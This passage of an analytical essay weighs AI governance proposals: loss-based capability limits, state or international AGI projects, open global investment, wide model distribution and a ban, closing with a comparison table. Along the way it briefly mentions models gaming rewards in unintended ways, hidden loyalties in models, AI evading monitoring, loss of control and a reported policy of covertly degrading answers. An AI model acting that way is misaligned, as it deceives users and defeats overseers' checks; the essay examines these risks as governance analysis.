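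Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for completing tasks well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives his figures. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o1 model both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5.

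Loss can even rank models' capabilities in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and a capability score of 137, while o3 had a loss of about 0.902 and a score of 149. If developers had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.90, they would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Developers could also game the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. That seems plausible, because a model rewarded for results can learn to get them in ways nobody intended. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so an inspector could compare how fast the companies' losses were falling but not the losses themselves.

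These objections are convincing against a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki had also proposed using other measurements, so he and Kaplan disagree less than it may seem. Kaplan wants to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Those measures are closer to the dangers, but they are harder to define, and companies could argue about them for a long time. Loss might still be useful as an early warning that a model needs closer testing.

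### Does asking for limits make developers fitter?

A ceiling on capability stops the leading companies first and lets everyone else catch up, which makes it hard to dismiss OpenAI's support for one as an attempt to protect itself from competitors. That suspicion better fits a licensing system, whose costs fall hardest on small newcomers. OpenAI also says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models at a real competitive disadvantage. This is some evidence of good motives, although the pause followed an embarrassing accident and the company was under pressure to do something.

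The proposal largely confirms the accountability charge against developers. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules are needed so that cautious companies don't fall behind, which implies that competition will weaken a company's good intentions. Pachocki had already argued in September that AI laboratories could not deal with the risks alone, according to Outlook Business. These admissions concern the developers' situation more than their character, but they are enough to support a critic's case for outside control.

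The proposal is also an admission that OpenAI's leaders don't know how to control a system far more capable than people. If they did, they wouldn't need to limit how capable it became. Nobody else knows how either, so their ignorance is no reason to hand the system to a ministry.

Someone who admits that he can't be trusted with unlimited power is better suited to run an AI company than someone who thinks he can. But the admission doesn't make him fit for that power, and it has little practical value until he accepts a limit that he can't remove. The companies may be unable to create such a limit alone. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products could break antitrust law, and companies outside the agreement, including those in China, could ignore it. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, so he seems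 to accept that developers need governments to restrain them, even if those governments are inept.

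## Proposals for who should hold advanced AI

Altman and Brockman want shared limits on AI, but such limits would not settle who should own what developers build within them. Some people would give ownership to the state or to a joint project of several countries. Others would let investors worldwide own the companies, or make powerful AI available to almost everyone. Supporters of a ban think nobody should have a superintelligence yet.

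### State control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expects the leading companies to merge "voluntarily", perhaps in a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, and to work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. After the most dangerous period, companies would return to civilian products.

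*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". No such project was publicly known in early December 2026.

Aschenbrenner's main reason is espionage. He thinks no private company can keep its models from Chinese spies, and that a company's own safety precautions hardly matter once its model is stolen. He also expects the last stage of development to resemble a war, with officials having only days to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run. Ordinary regulation would be too slow for that. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to him, raises the question of which hard step the United States could stop China from reproducing. If there isn't one, secrecy would achieve much less than it did for the atomic bomb.

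He trusts the state because its chain of command has been tested. American courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained a very powerful army for a long time, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also points out that nobody gives private companies nuclear weapons to keep the government's in check.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is incomplete because a president could use a superintelligence, but not a bomb, to replace his generals, which would remove one of the checks Aschenbrenner relies on. Secrecy would weaken other checks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died.

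Aschenbrenner admits he is "not confident" that a government project would be competent. Before the Manhattan Project began in earnest, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant, and an American committee ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible. The government recovered and built a bomb that everyone could see worked. But nobody has a comparable test of whether a superintelligence is safe.

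Spencer Ackerman's call to nationalise the companies, published in October 2026, is based more on distrust of their owners. Ackerman attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted, under which regulators would block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. He treats this as permission to harm up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't by itself legalise smaller harms. He makes a stronger point when he complains that the public can't tell whether the companies are building "an extinction machine" or exaggerating to attract investors.

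If the AI companies are exaggerating, the state would pay too much to buy them. If they are building something that could kill everyone, changing the owner won't make it safe, and the state should stop the work instead of buying them.

Governments could also own part of an AI company. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, says that Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies, and that Trump administration officials have reportedly discussed taking stakes or sharing profits. Thierer calls this "soft" nationalisation and opposes it along with the "hard" kind, because officials would start choosing which companies and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. His objection is strong against a stake with voting rights but weaker against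 a share of the profits alone, though even that would give the government a reason to be lenient on safety, since delays would reduce its income.

Both the case against developers and the case against regulators apply to nationalisation. It would weaken the profit motive, and voters could eventually replace the people in charge. But the state would probably employ the same researchers using the same methods, so the technical complaint against developers would still apply. The complaint about government incompetence would become more serious, because officials would have to direct the work and not just check it. There would be no independent company to refuse an improper request, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, and an outside regulator would have little hope of disciplining a project that the president favoured.

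### One shared project

Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Tabarrok, proposed a United Nations project in which a diverse group of countries could see all AGI research and vote on each major training run, with their own experts arguing about whether the run was safe. The reason to trust it is that suspicious governments would watch one another from inside the project.

Countries would find it difficult to agree on the voting rules. The United States and China would be unlikely to join if other countries could outvote them, and if every large country had a veto, any one of them could stop the project for reasons unrelated to safety. Bostrom adds that international bodies are often slow and that a staff drawn from nearly 200 countries would have trouble keeping secrets. An international project also wouldn't prevent anyone from starting a rival one.

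Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* uses Intelsat as its model. Intelsat was a consortium of governments that built a global satellite network and gave members votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The note concludes that most of the benefit would come from a monopoly on AGI development combined with limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. Intelsat had no monopoly, however, because the Soviet Union and its allies built a competing network. The note is part of *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which Forethought calls closer to work in progress than its usual publications.

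A smaller group of countries would be easier to assemble. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies run the largest training projects together with companies. He thinks this would be more legitimate than a project under one company or one country, though most of the world would still have no vote.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine what would change if all Western projects merged. The clearest benefit is less racing. Suppose a lone project has a 2 percent chance of losing control of its AI, while four competing projects, because they are more hurried, each have a 3 percent chance. If those risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the four loses control is about 11 percent (1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.11). The real gap would be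 smaller, because companies that use similar methods would tend to fail in the same circumstances.

The drawback of a single project is weaker outside checks. Rival developers have engineers who could recognise a hidden loyalty in a model and a commercial reason to expose it. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models, since a company that withheld them would lose customers to the others, and this keeps everyone else from falling too far behind. A single project could imitate this by letting many firms adapt and resell its models, but its leaders could cancel the arrangement.

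Rival projects aren't a complete safeguard either. If there are four projects, any of the four sets of leaders might plot, so the other projects must be able to stop a plot as well as notice it.

The effects on competition with China are harder to predict. Pooling Western chips might give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause before superintelligence. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Politicians would also find it hard to pause a project they had promoted as a way to beat China. A merged project would have fewer systems to guard and more money to guard them, but it would be a more attractive target. Forethought concludes that nobody should be confident that a merger would help, and guesses that it would probably do harm because it would concentrate power.

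That guess seems right if regulators can slow a race between separate companies. People who consider regulators hopeless have more reason to want a merger, but they would then have to rely on the same government to run or supervise the merged project.

### Spread ownership

Nick Bostrom's "open global investment" model would leave AGI with one or more companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host government would set safety rules and could block a product or halt development. In his fullest example, an American company sells shares to individuals, pension funds and foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, with each country limited to perhaps 20 percent.

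Under Bostrom's proposal, the US government would promise not to nationalise the AI company or tax away its profits. To make that promise more believable, the company could put data centres in several countries. Foreign governments might also hold cryptographic keys, so that the data centres would shut down if too many of those governments stopped sending approval. Bostrom thinks a Chinese official or billionaire who owned shares would have less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. He describes the model as basically the status quo with improvements, and says he isn't strongly convinced of it.

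He argues that nobody would have to trust a single holder, because the company and the government could restrain each other. Both would work within property law, which is much older and better tested than any new institution invented for AGI.

Bostrom also thinks his model is fairer than US nationalisation, which would leave out the 95.8 percent of people who aren't American. He compares them by Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. If all Americans had equal shares in a national project and nobody else had any, the global coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 minus the American share of world population, 0.042). For share ownership in general, he estimates 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and poor people would have almost no influence under either system, although he points out that governments and charities could buy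 shares on their behalf.

Owning shares also doesn't guarantee control. Bostrom's example includes ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000. If 1 percent of the shares were special and the rest ordinary, the special shares would carry 91 percent of the votes (10 ÷ 10.99). He would like votes to be widely spread, but founders have good reason to keep them, as Anthropic's founders did when the company went public.

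A more serious problem is that under this model, many powerful people would profit more if AI advanced faster. Bostrom wants politicians and business leaders to own shares so that they will defend the company against confiscation. Those shares would also give them a reason to oppose an expensive safety rule or a pause, which is close to regulatory capture by design. The foreign data centres that protected the company from seizure could also make it harder for its own government to shut it down.

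Bostrom concedes that regulation would be too slow if AI improved very quickly. The government might then need its own representatives inside the company, and much would depend on the judgement of the people in key positions. His model therefore also relies on a few executives and officials in the most dangerous period. They would at least have different employers, which is better than putting all of them under one president.

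### Wide distribution of AI itself

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would spread the technology itself more widely, since shareholders can own an AI company without being able to use its best models. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. They prefer resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks and limit the damage.

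Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email may be advertising or an attempt to steal passwords, and only the sender knows which. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the theft whether a person or an AI wrote the message. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on screening people who order dangerous materials. They add that defenders need good AI too, for example to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

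Restricting AI can create new dangers. If restrictions leave thousands of businesses dependent on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect restrictions to become harsher and less effective as training gets cheaper. They don't have to justify trusting any particular holder, because they want nobody to have enough power to make trust an urgent question.

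"AI as Normal Technology" (2025) bases its argument on people remaining in control of AI. The paper considers superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea, but concedes that releasing open models could make a superintelligence harder to control if this view is wrong. It therefore recommends pursuing such policies cautiously, being ready to change course, and putting more effort into measures that help in either case, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

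Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still think slow-moving organisations will limit how fast AI changes society, and that institutions need major reforms to cope. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available. This strengthens the case for resilience, because society will need defences even if restricting AI would have been wiser. The British institute's hacking tests suggest there is little time to prepare them.

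In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski makes a related argument for open research. He objects that a few companies decide who may work at the frontier of AI. In 2026, for example, Anthropic adopted a policy that could secretly worsen its model's answers to people who seemed to be using it to train a competitor, then reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski complains that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make". He wants public and private donors to fund a research commons that would give independent scientists access to the best models and enough computing power to study them. He admits that the commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets.

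Independent research is valuable, as Transluce showed when it found traces of OpenAI's agents on government websites. But scientists can examine a model in a secure laboratory without anyone releasing it for public download, so Konwinski's argument supports open research much better than open release.

Widespread access makes misuse more likely. If one user in a million wanted to cause mass deaths, a model with 100 million users would have 100 such users. Screening that stopped 95 percent of them would leave five. A society can survive five successful email frauds but perhaps not five engineered epidemics, so defences against biological attacks have to be in place before the models are widely available. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite the long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics. A resilient society also needs competent public health agencies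 and well-maintained computer systems, and a government too inept to inspect five AI companies would probably struggle to provide them.

Spreading models would also equalise power less than it seems, because someone running a downloaded model on one computer would have far less power than a company running millions of copies. It would still make it harder for a small group to become the only one with capable AI.

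People who disagree about superintelligence can agree on some policies. Kapoor et al. (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, support transparency from developers, independent audits and better government tracking of AI. They would also keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own or improving itself unmonitored.

### Nobody, until it is safe

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists and the public support it. The world wouldn't have to trust anyone with a superintelligence while the ban lasted. A ban is also the most direct answer to Aguirre's fear that no owner would stay in control. Its supporters can also argue that everyone would share the danger of building a superintelligence, while the benefits might go mainly to one or two countries.

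A ban, like a pause, would require less judgement from officials than a licensing system. But they would still have to decide, before training began, which projects might produce a superintelligence, and then find anyone who ignored the ban.

Belfield proposes regulating frontier AI by requiring companies to notify their governments before large training runs and having inspectors check data centres. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would monitor national regulators, and countries that failed its standards couldn't import advanced chips. He thinks the chip supply is concentrated enough for this to work. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls.

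Inspectors could test a random sample of chips rather than every one. Belfield describes a system that does this by sending coded challenges, which chips busy with a secret training run would be slow to answer. If a company had secretly diverted 1 percent of the chips on an official register, testing 300 at random would give inspectors about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one diverted chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Random testing wouldn't find chips that were never registered, so the main difficulty is keeping the register complete, including in countries that don't want inspectors.

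Belfield expects the full system to take years or decades and, like Barnett, recognises that cheaper training would undermine it. A ban could fail completely if inspectors missed a single successful project, whereas a regulator that misjudges one company's safety report may get another chance.

Governments would also have to decide when to end the ban. Officials could choose scientists who agreed with them, or treat a favourable opinion poll as strong public support. If scientists learned to build superintelligence safely, people would again argue about who should hold it, though they would know more by then and might have built better institutions.

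### How the proposals compare

The ratings below are rough judgements, and they assume that each proposal works more or less as its supporters intend.

| Proposal | Misuse | Seizure of power | Loss of control | Demands on state capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State control | Low if security is good, since few people have access | Highest risk, because the head of government already commands the armed forces | Less racing at home, but possibly more with China | Very high: the state directs the work and has to police itself |
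| One shared project | Low if security is good, though a large international staff is harder to vet | Lower than under one state if members can really overrule the host country | Good chance to slow down, but only if nobody starts a rival project | Very high: a treaty, joint management and a way to stop rivals |
| Open global investment | Depends on the host government's safety rules | Company and government check each other, but founders may keep most of the votes | Little direct protection, because owners profit from speed | High: regulators have to keep up with the company |
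| Wide distribution | Highest risk until defences improve | Harder for one group to dominate, though computing power stays unequal | Weak protection, since nobody can recall a released model | High: many public bodies need better defences |
| Ban until safe | Prevents misuse of superintelligence but not of weaker AI | A coup using weaker AI remains possible | Best protection if governments can enforce it | Very high: chip tracking and inspections in many countries |
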